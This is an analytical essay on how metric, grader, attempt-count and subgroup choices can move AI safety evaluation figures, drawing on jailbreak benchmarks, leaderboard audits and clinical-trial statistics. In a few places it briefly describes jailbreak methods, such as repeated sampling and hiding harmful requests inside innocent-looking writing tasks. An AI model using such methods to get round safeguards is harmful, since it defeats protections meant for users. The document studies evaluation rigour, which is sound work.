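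Some evaluations are not worth running on every model. Anthropic may skip expensive work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to the risk, and warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

More seriously, developers may look for fewer problems. If a company must publish every score, each new test could embarrass it, and managers may prefer not to run one. The reporting rule suggested earlier would ease this pressure by exempting early snapshots, which staff could then test in private. But a developer could then look for problems only in the early snapshots and run only the reassuring tests on the final model. To prevent that, the rule would also have to require staff to retest the final model for any serious problem they had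 found earlier.

Such a rule would work only if developers had to follow it. Where reporting is voluntary, a company that finds the duties too heavy can publish a shorter card. It is hard to guess from AsPredicted's experience how many would do so, because scientists need to publish to build their careers, whereas an AI company can sell a model without publishing much about it.

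## How far the choice of metric can move a safety figure

If every reasonable metric gave about the same answer, it would hardly matter who picked the metric or when, and much of the effort put into registration, standard forms and outside testing would be wasted.

The bleeding reanalysis mentioned earlier shows how much a result can depend on how the outcome is defined. In *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, Kahan and Jairath (2018) reanalysed TRIGGER, a trial of 936 patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Some hospitals gave a blood transfusion when a patient's haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre, and others waited until it fell below 8. The main clinical outcome was further bleeding, and Kahan and Jairath varied three parts of its definition. An odds ratio below 1 means that further bleeding was less likely among patients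 at the hospitals that waited.

| What counts as further bleeding | Evidence required | Odds ratio, in hospital (95% interval) | Odds ratio, up to day 28 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bleeding that stopped and restarted | Direct view of the bleeding | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.50) | 0.39 (0.20 to 0.76) |
| Only bleeding that stopped and restarted | Direct view or a doctor's judgement | 0.46 (0.22 to 0.98) | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.86) |
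| Also bleeding that never stopped | Direct view of the bleeding | 0.54 (0.22 to 1.33) | 0.50 (0.32 to 0.78) |
| Also bleeding that never stopped | Direct view or a doctor's judgement | 0.94 (0.37 to 2.40) | 0.83 (0.50 to 1.37) |

Five of the eight results are statistically significant. TRIGGER's own definition gives 0.50, near the middle of the eight, and Prieto and colleagues note that the reanalysis is not evidence of selective reporting in that trial. But a team free to choose a definition after seeing the results could have reported either a dramatic effect or none. No definition reversed the direction of the effect, and the most extreme result is based on only 17 patients who bled again. Because this is a single trial, it shows that the choice of definition can change a result this much, but not how often it does.

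Kahan and Jairath suggest registering the computer code that derives the outcome from the raw data. AI developers could do this more easily than doctors, since software already grades most of their tests. *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 115 recent medical trials and found that definitions of bleeding around surgery still varied widely.

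### Counting attempts or counting requests

In the invented model report from earlier, the attack success rate was 4% per attempt but 31% per request, because a request counted as a successful attack if any of its ten attempts succeeded. If an attacker makes k independent attempts at a request, each with probability p of success, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% rate per attempt and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

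That calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% rate. If a tenth of the requests have a rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 0%, the average per attempt is still 2%, but the rate per request can never exceed 10%.

| Attempts at each request | Every request has a 2% rate | A tenth have a 20% rate, the rest 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, the rate per request is lower when some requests succeed more often than others. The earlier estimates for ten tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon (13% and 44%) assumed that every request had the same success rate, so they are probably too high. Readers cannot convert between the rate per attempt and the rate per request without knowing how success rates vary across requests. Developers who want to be clear should report the rate per request after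 one, ten and a hundred attempts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes published comparisons that set success over many attempts against success on a single attempt. In one, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one success, while the established method was judged on a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time on a given request would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but these two percentages do not establish that.

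Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how far repetition alone could raise a rate. They sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses more random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in the original study had scored 88%, although with a different grader. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A high success rate on requests like that is weak evidence about safety, even if researchers count the responses carefully.

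### Changing the grader

A separate language model usually judges which of a model's responses are harmful, following written instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of these instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One grading model applied each version to the same responses, which six models had given to 400 requests. The harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and changes in phrasing alone moved it by up to 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

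Much of the change came from copyright, where the rate shifted by 39.6 points, perhaps because people also disagree about when a paraphrase is harmful. For chemical and biological requests, it shifted by 4.3 points. A developer reporting on biological weapons therefore has less reason to worry about how the instructions are worded than one whose figure includes copyright. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 versions, and eight of the 15 pairs of models almost never changed places. But when Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the version of the instructions in 84% of the samples. Zhang had no human judgements to compare with, and so could not determine which version was most accurate.

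Replacing the whole scoring method can have a much larger effect. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used the scorers from five benchmarks to rate responses to each benchmark's prompts. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of the responses to its own prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The first scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, and the second requires specific harmful details, so a developer could defend either figure.

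Changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested only 13 models and call this finding suggestive. As in Zhang's study, the clearest differences between models persisted. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing always ranked among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were less stable, and one model tuned for finance moved by nine places. The benchmarks' rankings of models matched fairly well on refusing fraud, but poorly on privacy and political campaigning.

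Using the same grader for every model can still distort a comparison. Let a be the true share of harmful responses, t the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate will average ta + f(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both respond harmfully half the time, and a grader that grades about 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the grader catches 90% of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the other model, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the grader makes different mistakes on it. Developers should therefore check the grader against human ratings separately for each model they compare, since a single accuracy figure would hide the problem.

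### Keeping the best of ten

Chance can also produce a flattering figure if a developer tests several versions of a model and reports only the best result. Suppose ten versions all have a true failure rate of 20%, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 400 requests. The standard error of each result is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten results will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, below the true rate. The developer would report about 17% for a version that is no better than the other nine.

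*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes this effect, known as the winner's curse, on AI leaderboards. It proposes correcting scores for the effect and grouping models into tiers when their order is uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies could privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, and publish only the best one. In its simulation, where variants averaged a score of 1,200, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points.

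Three points could easily move a model past a threshold, but the bias is small compared with the 24 points Zhang got by rewriting the grader's instructions. The developer can easily remove the bias by choosing the best version on one set of requests, testing that version again on a new set, and reporting the second result whatever it is. Testing all ten versions on the same requests also reduces the bias, because a lucky set of requests then helps every version.

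### A virology test in two formats

The answer format of a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's report for o3 included a virology test on troubleshooting laboratory work, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 looked no more capable. Reed and colleagues, in their comparison of model reports with STREAM, compared these scores with later results from SecureBio, which makes the test and recommends a harder format where the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

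SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. The report also stated which format it used. Scores on the easier format may have been close to their ceiling, and the questions changed slightly between the two versions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader of the o3 report would have concluded that this dangerous capability had stopped growing, and the later test suggests that it had not. Naming the format at least makes such a mistake easier to trace. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model, states that it used the multiple-response format for its virology test and for a related test on human pathogens.

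### Metrics that reward the wrong behaviour

VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control robots, gives each model a safety cost, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer robot. In July 2026 its maintainers rewrote the scoring code and described the change as a non-breaking bug fix. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, ran the old and new code on a robot that never moved. The old code recorded teapots as fallen in 87% of trials because it compared their positions with the wrong starting point. The new code recorded no falls in 5,720 checks.

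The old code penalized a fall only when the robot completed its task, so more capable robots received higher penalties. Jiang scored the same recordings of two models with both the old and new code. π0 succeeded in 89% of its runs and SmolVLA in 36%. Under the old code, π0 had an average penalty of 6.4 and SmolVLA 3.9, so SmolVLA looked safer. Under the new code, the averages were 1.1 and 15.3, so π0 looked much safer. Jiang warns against treating either order as a safety ranking, since the new code mostly penalizes failed runs.

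Reversals like this were uncommon. In an exploratory comparison that included other models and tasks, Jiang found eight significant reversals among 47 pairs and counted only two towards the audit's findings. Five of the eight disappeared when Jiang excluded a model whose published version did not work properly. However, 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries appear to come from the old code, and nobody has rescored them.

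*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark where a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which ones are unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models, all of which can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. On balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the same program scores 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

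Wang and colleagues also warned that comparing benchmarks on only a few models can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm (rank correlation −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

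A more robust finding is that models that scored as safer on AgentHarm also resisted a separate set of jailbreaks better, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. The correlation was 0.67 with a different grader, though the uncertainty is wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and results from tests of different behaviours agree much less. Among 12 models in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection. Both results could be accurate, but a developer that published only the AgentDojo result would mislead readers if it called that result a measure of agent safety.

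### The same requests with and without an attack

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the model responds to the same requests in plain form. MLCommons, an industry consortium, builds this comparison into its jailbreak benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, both in plain form and in altered forms meant to get around safeguards, and scored both sets with the same automated grader. The resilience gap is the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share under attack.

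| | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 points |
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 points |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 points |

Under attack, violent crimes and sexual content look almost equally well protected. The results on plain requests show that the models' safeguards against helping with violent crime were strong until somebody tried to get around them, while those for sexual content were weak even without an attack. The gap between the two results would be just as misleading by itself, because it is zero both for a model that answers every harmful request and for one that refuses everything. Developers should report the result on plain requests, the result under attack, and the gap.

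Three of the eight models had a negative gap, meaning they seemed safer under attack. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models had recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or given harmful responses that the grader could not decode. The average gap was much smaller than the 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but the researchers warn against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and grader had all changed.

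Readers cannot use the grader's published error rates to correct the benchmark's results. On a set of 859 responses labelled by people, the grader missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. If it had wrongly flagged the same share of harmless responses in the main test, it would have reported at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even for perfectly safe models. It reported 11.1% and 18.7%, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share there. That is better for the benchmark, but the published rates don't show how much smaller the share was.

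### What a sensitivity table should show

A sensitivity table gives the main result again under other reasonable choices, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one of them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend reporting how results change under other scoring methods, and Zhang suggests giving the range across several wordings of the grader's instructions. Here is a table for the invented safeguard test from earlier, where the developer had promised to call its safeguards adequate only if the whole confidence interval lay below 10%:

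| What changes | Successful attacks, out of 400 requests | 95% interval | Wholly below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ten attempts, registered grader) | 34, or 8.5% | 6.1% to 11.6% | No |
| One attempt at each request | 9, or 2.3% | 1.2% to 4.2% | Yes |
| Fifty attempts at each request | 46, or 11.5% | 8.7% to 15.0% | No |
| A different grading model | 30, or 7.5% | 5.3% to 10.5% | No |
| Partial help also counts as harmful | 47, or 11.8% | 9.0% to 15.3% | No |
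| Only complete, working instructions count | 19, or 4.8% | 3.1% to 7.3% | Yes |

The safeguards pass only if attackers give up after one attempt or if only complete, working instructions count as harmful. A developer that believes its real attackers give up that easily can argue for measuring a single attempt, but readers will know how much the result depends on that assumption.

The developer has to register the rows as well as the main metric, or it could pick five alternatives that happen to agree. Each row should change one thing, with a final row for the worst reasonable combination if the choices are likely to reinforce each other. If the developer concludes that a new model is safer than the last one, the table needs both models in every row. It should also give the score of a trivial system, such as one that refuses everything, since Jiang's motionless robot and the program that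 always answers "unsafe" revealed faults that were not visible in ordinary results. Most of this takes little extra work because the developer can regrade saved responses without running the model again. Only the rows with more attempts or different safeguards need new tests.

Nobody yet knows how often such choices would reverse a conclusion in a real model report. The studies so far mostly cover open models and public leaderboards, and researchers may be more likely to audit a metric that already looks suspicious. A fair estimate would start with a random sample of published conclusions, for example that a model stays below a risk threshold or is safer than its predecessor. Outside researchers would list the reasonable alternatives to the developer's choices before seeing any responses, then regrade the saved responses and count how many conclusions changed. They would also need to rerun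 some tests with more attempts and other safeguard settings, which is possible only while the developer still has the original model available.

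## When averages mislead and when subgroup figures do

A developer's headline figure can change because the mix of requests has changed, even if the developer fixed the metric, the grader and the number of attempts before testing. Reporting a result for each part of the test would expose this. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include such breakdowns, which they called disaggregated results.

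Clinical researchers have warned for decades that if a trial team divides its patients into enough subgroups, the treatment will seem to work in some and fail in others by luck alone. Doctors may then withhold a useful drug or prescribe a useless one. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues note that the FDA has required trial results by age, race and gender since 1998. A model report needs to guard against both averages that hide real failures and subgroup results that suggest false ones.

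### A total that improves while every part gets worse

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 1,000 harmful requests each, but uses fewer hard requests the second time:

| Safe responses | Old version, old test | New version, new test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard requests | 400 of 500, or 80% | 150 of 200, or 75% |
| Easy requests | 490 of 500, or 98% | 776 of 800, or 97% |
| All requests | 890 of 1,000, or 89% | 926 of 1,000, or 92.6% |

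The new version is worse on both hard and easy requests, yet its total is 3.6 points higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The total is a weighted average, and the weight on hard requests has fallen from 50% to 20%. With the old weights, the new version would score 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 97%, or 86%, which is 3 points lower than the old one. The developer may not have intended this and may have added easy requests only to cover more topics.

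Failure rates can differ widely between parts of a real test. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 538 risky queries in Chinese and 8,877 versions of them altered to get around safeguards. The models gave unsafe responses to 0.9–3.4% of the plain queries and 11.7–30.1% of the altered ones. Altered queries make up 94% of the test, so the overall rates (11.1–28.4%) barely reflect the results on plain ones. A model that failed on 1% of plain queries and 12% of altered ones would have an overall failure rate of 11.4% on this mix and 6.5% on an even mix.

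Averages over people can mislead in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Among the people it labelled as smiling, mistakes were much more common for older men than for other groups. For men as a whole, the more notable problem was missing real smiles, so a breakdown by sex alone would not have revealed the problem for older men. Their other sample card covers a program that scores comments for toxicity. The program's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better.

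They also recount a failed 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory workers were men, so looking at sex and race separately did not show how the company treated Black women.

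### Models with similar totals and different weak points

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 3,489 harmful prompts in English and Chinese, without filters or other outside safeguards. Three of the models had overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, but they differed more in some categories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsafe responses to 20.1% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 13.0% for Kimi-K2.6. The biggest gap was for radiological and nuclear material, where the three models ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Broad categories could also hide differences. The three models were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on crime and violence, but 8.3 points apart on its animal welfare subcategory.

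The nuclear gap of 14.4 points is the largest across 34 subcategories, and chance alone could produce a gap that size. Suppose the prompts were spread evenly, with about 100 in each subcategory, and all three models had a true unsafe rate of 20% in every subcategory. The largest gap would then typically be about 15 points, or somewhat less because the models answered the same prompts. The nuclear gap may well be real, but a reader should want to see it again on new prompts before choosing a model because of it.

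The differences by attack type are far too large for this explanation. When Li and colleagues hid harmful requests inside elaborate but innocent-looking writing tasks, the unsafe rate rose by a factor of 1.9 to 8.4 for every model and exceeded 40% for eight of the 11. For most models, the rate was also slightly higher in Chinese than in English, and it rose as a conversation went on.

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, found similar patterns using software from Aymara, a company that sells such tests. Mistral Small and Grok 3 had similar averages across ten areas of risk, with 70.3% and 68.7% of responses rated safe. But in their weakest areas, Mistral Small scored 9.1% and Grok 3 scored 40.9%. With 22 prompts per area, those scores represent only 2 and 9 safe responses, so this comparison is also rather fragile.

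The evidence is much stronger for a weakness that all 20 models share. None of them responded safely to even half of the prompts about privacy and impersonation, and the average rate of safe responses was 24.3% in that area, compared with 73.2% across all ten areas. Contreras counted any impersonation of a public figure as a violation, but developers may regard it as harmless satire, so part of the result is a disagreement about the rules. A reader who saw only the overall average would not know about the weakness or the disagreement.

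### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people who had just had a heart attack. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the investigators divided the patients by star sign. *Current misconception 3* gives the number of deaths within a month:

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
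| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

In one trial, aspirin appeared to do nothing for Libras and Geminis, save many lives among everyone else, and halve the death rate among Capricorns. Nobody believes that aspirin's effect depends on a patient's birthday, so the sensible estimate for a Libra is the average effect across the whole trial.

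With 20 independent subgroups and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%, the same as for 20 outcomes. Some trial teams have tested far more. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* (Sun, Briel et al., 2009) mentions a cardiovascular trial that reported 23 subgroup variables and 17 outcomes. Testing every combination would mean 391 tests, of which about 20 would be significant by chance.

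An AI developer could advertise a result that comes from the same kind of luck. If a model has a true failure rate of 10% in each of 20 harm categories and is tested on 50 requests per category, there is about a 50% chance that at least one category will show no more than one failure. The developer could then truthfully report a test failure rate of 2% or less for that category and leave the other 19 out of its summary.

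### Subgroups in trial plans and trial reports

Trial teams often report subgroup analyses they did not plan and omit ones they planned. Kasenda, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2014), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, obtained 894 trial protocols from six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada and found full journal articles for 515 of the trials. Of these articles, 132 (26%) included subgroup analyses although the protocol had mentioned none, and 64 (12%) included none although the trial team had planned some in the protocol.

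Authors' claims that they had specified at least one subgroup analysis in advance were not very reliable. Of the 81 articles with such a claim, 28 (35%) reported trials whose protocols contained no subgroup analysis. Some of these claims may still have been true, because 12 of the 28 trials had a separate statistical analysis plan and Kasenda and colleagues could not see every plan. Readers could not check, because those plans were not public either.

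Li, Abbade and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, found that the share of trial reports that departed from their plans on subgroups ranged from 12% to 100% across studies. Any one study's figure is therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is, although no study found it to be rare.

In *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (2012), Sun, Briel and colleagues examined 64 trials whose authors claimed that the effect on the primary outcome differed between subgroups. They checked each claim against ten criteria, including whether the authors had stated the hypothesis in advance, whether they had tested five or fewer subgroups, and whether earlier studies had found the same thing. Of the 64 claims, 54 (84%) met four criteria or fewer. Only six trials had a significant interaction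 test, which directly compares the effects in the subgroups. Even among the 20 claims that authors made most confidently, only three met more than five criteria.

Sun and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that their criteria identify true subgroup claims. But most of the criteria follow from simple logic, and a claim that fails nearly all of them has little to support it. They also cite their earlier finding that industry-funded trials are more likely than others to report subgroups when the main result is not significant, which suggests that companies look for favorable subgroup results when the overall result is disappointing.

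### Comparing subgroups with each other

The most common statistical mistake with subgroups is to test each one separately and then compare which results are significant. Suppose an update to a model reduces unsafe responses from 50 of 500 to 30 of 500 in English, and from 20 of 200 to 14 of 200 in Hindi. The fall in English is significant (p = 0.02) and the fall in Hindi is not (p = 0.28), but this difference in significance does not show that the update works only in English.

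An interaction test compares the two falls, which are 4 points and 3 points. They differ by 1 point, with a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of about 0.76, so there is no evidence that the update works less well in Hindi. The Hindi result missed significance mainly because the sample was smaller. But the test does not prove that the update works as well in Hindi, since the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +7 points.

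In *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials*, Vollenweider, Boyd and Puhan (2011) looked at 161 trials of treatments for chronic diseases. About a quarter included a subgroup analysis, and only 23% of those reported an interaction test.

An interaction test is not enough if somebody picked the subgroups after seeing the results. An interaction test on the ISIS-2 deaths, comparing patients born under Libra or Gemini with those born under the other ten signs, gives a p-value of about 0.01, assuming equal numbers of patients on aspirin and placebo. That would look like good evidence that aspirin's effect depends on star sign if the two signs had been chosen in advance. But they stood out only afterwards, and there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12. Multiplying the p-value by 66, a simple way to allow for the choice, gives about 0.7.

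This adjustment is called a Bonferroni correction, and it is the simplest way to correct for multiple tests. An investigator who runs 20 tests can equivalently set the significance threshold for each at 0.25% instead of 5%, which reduces the chance of at least one false finding from 64% to about 5%. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect.

A correction cannot make up for a poorly chosen test. Contreras used a different correction to compare all 20 models and found no significant difference between any two, even though the safest scored 86% and the least safe 52%. The test treated the large differences between areas of risk as noise, although every model had faced the same areas. On 226 prompts, a gap of 34 points is about eight standard errors, far more than chance could explain even with 190 pairs of models to compare. Contreras also suspects that the differences are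 real and attributes the lack of significant results to the small number of areas. Comparing the models area by area would probably have detected the differences without more data.

Partial pooling is a compromise between taking every subgroup figure at face value and using only the overall rate. It moves each subgroup's rate part of the way towards the overall rate, and moves small subgroups further because their figures are noisier. The weight on a subgroup's own figure is τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across subgroups and s is the standard error of the subgroup's figure.

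Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests overall but on 5 of 30 in Hindi, or 16.7%. For 30 requests at a 5% failure rate, the standard error is about 4 points. If the true rates for different languages have a standard deviation of about 3 points, partial pooling gives the Hindi result a weight of 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36, and the pooled estimate for Hindi is 5 + 0.36 × 11.7, or 9.2%. This is probably a better guess than either 5% or 16.7%. The developer should still report the 5 of 30 beside it, because partial pooling also makes a language with a truly dangerous failure rate look closer to average.

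Medical reporting checklists include much of this advice. Under CONSORT 2025, described by Hopewell and colleagues, trial authors must separate planned analyses from unplanned ones, describe how they analysed subgroups, and report every subgroup analysis they performed. Where relevant, they must also discuss imprecision and the number of analyses among the trial's limitations.

ICEMAN, a tool for judging claimed differences between subgroups, has five core questions for trials. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* lists three of them: whether the investigators correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supported it, and whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The other two concern how many subgroups the investigators tested and whether they avoided arbitrary cut-offs. *Effect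 Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* explains that dividing a continuous variable into categories at cut-offs discards information and can bias the result. A developer that reported figures for "short" and "long" conversations could change both by moving the boundary from ten messages to fifteen.

### Why a small subgroup suits the developer

All of these methods guard against claiming a difference that does not exist, but an AI developer usually hopes to find no difference. A stricter standard for declaring a difference therefore makes it easier for the developer to report a reassuring result.

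If a model fails on 5% of harmful requests in English and 10% in Hindi, a developer that tests 100 requests in each language will find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. If it also corrects for 20 comparisons, that falls to about 5% of the time. Otherwise, it could truthfully write that it "found no significant difference between languages", although the model fails twice as often in Hindi. Even without a correction, the developer would need about 430 requests in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

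Subgroup figures have misled medical regulators too. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for preventing strokes in 585 people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. Only 179 of them were women, and the subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin did not help women. The FDA approved the treatment only for men and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

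ICEMAN judges differences that somebody has claimed, so it does not solve the problem. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* used it to assess whether the nets worked differently in rural and mixed areas, and gave the difference very low credibility. But a note in the paper adds that the tool "is not intended to rule out a true difference". A developer would therefore be misusing ICEMAN if it cited a low credibility rating as proof that its model was equally safe for everyone.

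Perfect scores on small subgroups are just as easy to misread. A model with a true failure rate of 10% would still get through 30 requests without a failure about 4% of the time (0.9^30). After n requests with no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, which is 9.5% for 30 requests. In the tests by Contreras, 12 of the 20 models had a perfect score on misinformation, but with only 22 prompts the bound for each is nearly 13%. A developer needs about 300 requests without a failure to lower the bound to 1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000.

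The remedy is to apply the rule from the invented safeguard test to each category separately, instead of looking for a significant difference. The model then passes only if every category's whole confidence interval lies below the registered limit. A small sample produces a wide interval, so testing too few requests now makes the model less likely to pass.

This rule also needs no multiplicity correction to prevent false reassurance. If any category has a true failure rate at the limit, its interval will fall wholly below the limit only about 2.5% of the time, and the chance that every category passes cannot be higher than that. The rule does make false alarms more likely as categories are added, because a safe model has more chances to fail by bad luck. Developers can reduce that risk by testing more requests, although near-copies would add little information.

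### A model card table, before and after

Here is a table that an invented developer might publish, with nothing false in it:

| Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Self-harm | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The developer had actually tested four categories in English and changed the number of requests in each between versions. It had also translated 50 requests per category into Hindi. A better table would use categories and weights that the developer fixed before testing:

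| Unsafe responses to harmful requests (95% interval) | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10 of 250, or 4.0% (2.2% to 7.2%) | 20 of 400, or 5.0% (3.3% to 7.6%) |
| **Cyberattacks (worst category)** | 40 of 250, or 16.0% (12.0% to 21.1%) | 17 of 100, or 17.0% (10.9% to 25.5%) |
| Fraud | 20 of 250, or 8.0% (5.2% to 12.0%) | 17 of 200, or 8.5% (5.4% to 13.2%) |
| Self-harm | 5 of 250, or 2.0% (0.9% to 4.6%) | 6 of 300, or 2.0% (0.9% to 4.3%) |
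| Total with 25% weight on each category | 7.5% (5.9% to 9.1%) | 8.1% (5.9% to 10.3%) |
| Total without weights | 75 of 1,000, or 7.5% | 60 of 1,000, or 6.0% |
| Hindi, 50 requests per category | 20 of 200, or 10.0% (6.6% to 14.9%) | 22 of 200, or 11.0% (7.4% to 16.1%) |
| Exploratory: requests that appear to come from a teenager | Not tested | 3 of 30, or 10.0% (3.5% to 25.6%) |

With constant weights, the improvement disappears. The unsafe rate rises by 0.6 points, with an interval of −2.1 to +3.3 points, so the test does not show whether the new version is better or worse. The unweighted total fell because the developer used fewer requests about cyberattacks, where the model is weakest, and more about weapons and self-harm, where it is stronger.

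Readers can also see that the developer has the least information about cyberattacks, the category where it needs the most. It cut the number of cyberattack requests from 250 to 100, and the interval now extends above 25%. Cyberattacks had the worst result for both versions, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the worst of several noisy figures tends to look worse than it is.

The Hindi rate is 2.9 points above the weighted English total, but the interval for that difference includes zero, so the developer should not claim either that the model is less safe in Hindi or that it is equally safe in both languages. Staff came up with the teenager row during testing. Its three unsafe responses are enough reason to investigate immediately, but estimating the rate will take a larger test, which the developer can register for the next version.

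Equal weights are easy to understand but somewhat arbitrary. A developer could instead weight each category by how often people make requests of that kind or by how much harm those requests could cause, as long as it sets the weights in advance and applies them to both versions. If it later has a good reason to change the weights, it can report totals under both the old and new weights for one release.

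### Which subgroups to require

Nobody can require every breakdown. The 16 policy areas and seven languages in Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 give 112 combinations, and testing each with 300 requests would take 33,600 requests, before adding attack types or age groups. But if developers choose the breakdowns themselves, they can leave out the embarrassing ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model card list both the factors likely to matter and the factors the developer reports, and explain any difference. That would at least make a missing breakdown visible, though they doubt that model cards can be standardised enough to prevent misleading results.

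Replication would be a fair way to choose which breakdowns model cards must report. Researchers could take a large test with many breakdowns, split the requests at random into two halves, and look for differences between subgroups in the first half. They would then check which differences reappeared in the second half, in other models and in later versions. Breakdowns whose differences kept reappearing would be compulsory. The others could remain optional, except where a single failure would be so serious that readers need the figure anyway, as with biological weapons.

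Some of this work could start now. Yang and colleagues have published all 37,660 of their records, and those for altered queries include the risk category and the type of alteration. Li, Huang and colleagues plan to release their prompts, which would let others check whether the nuclear gap also appears in new responses and in each half of the test.

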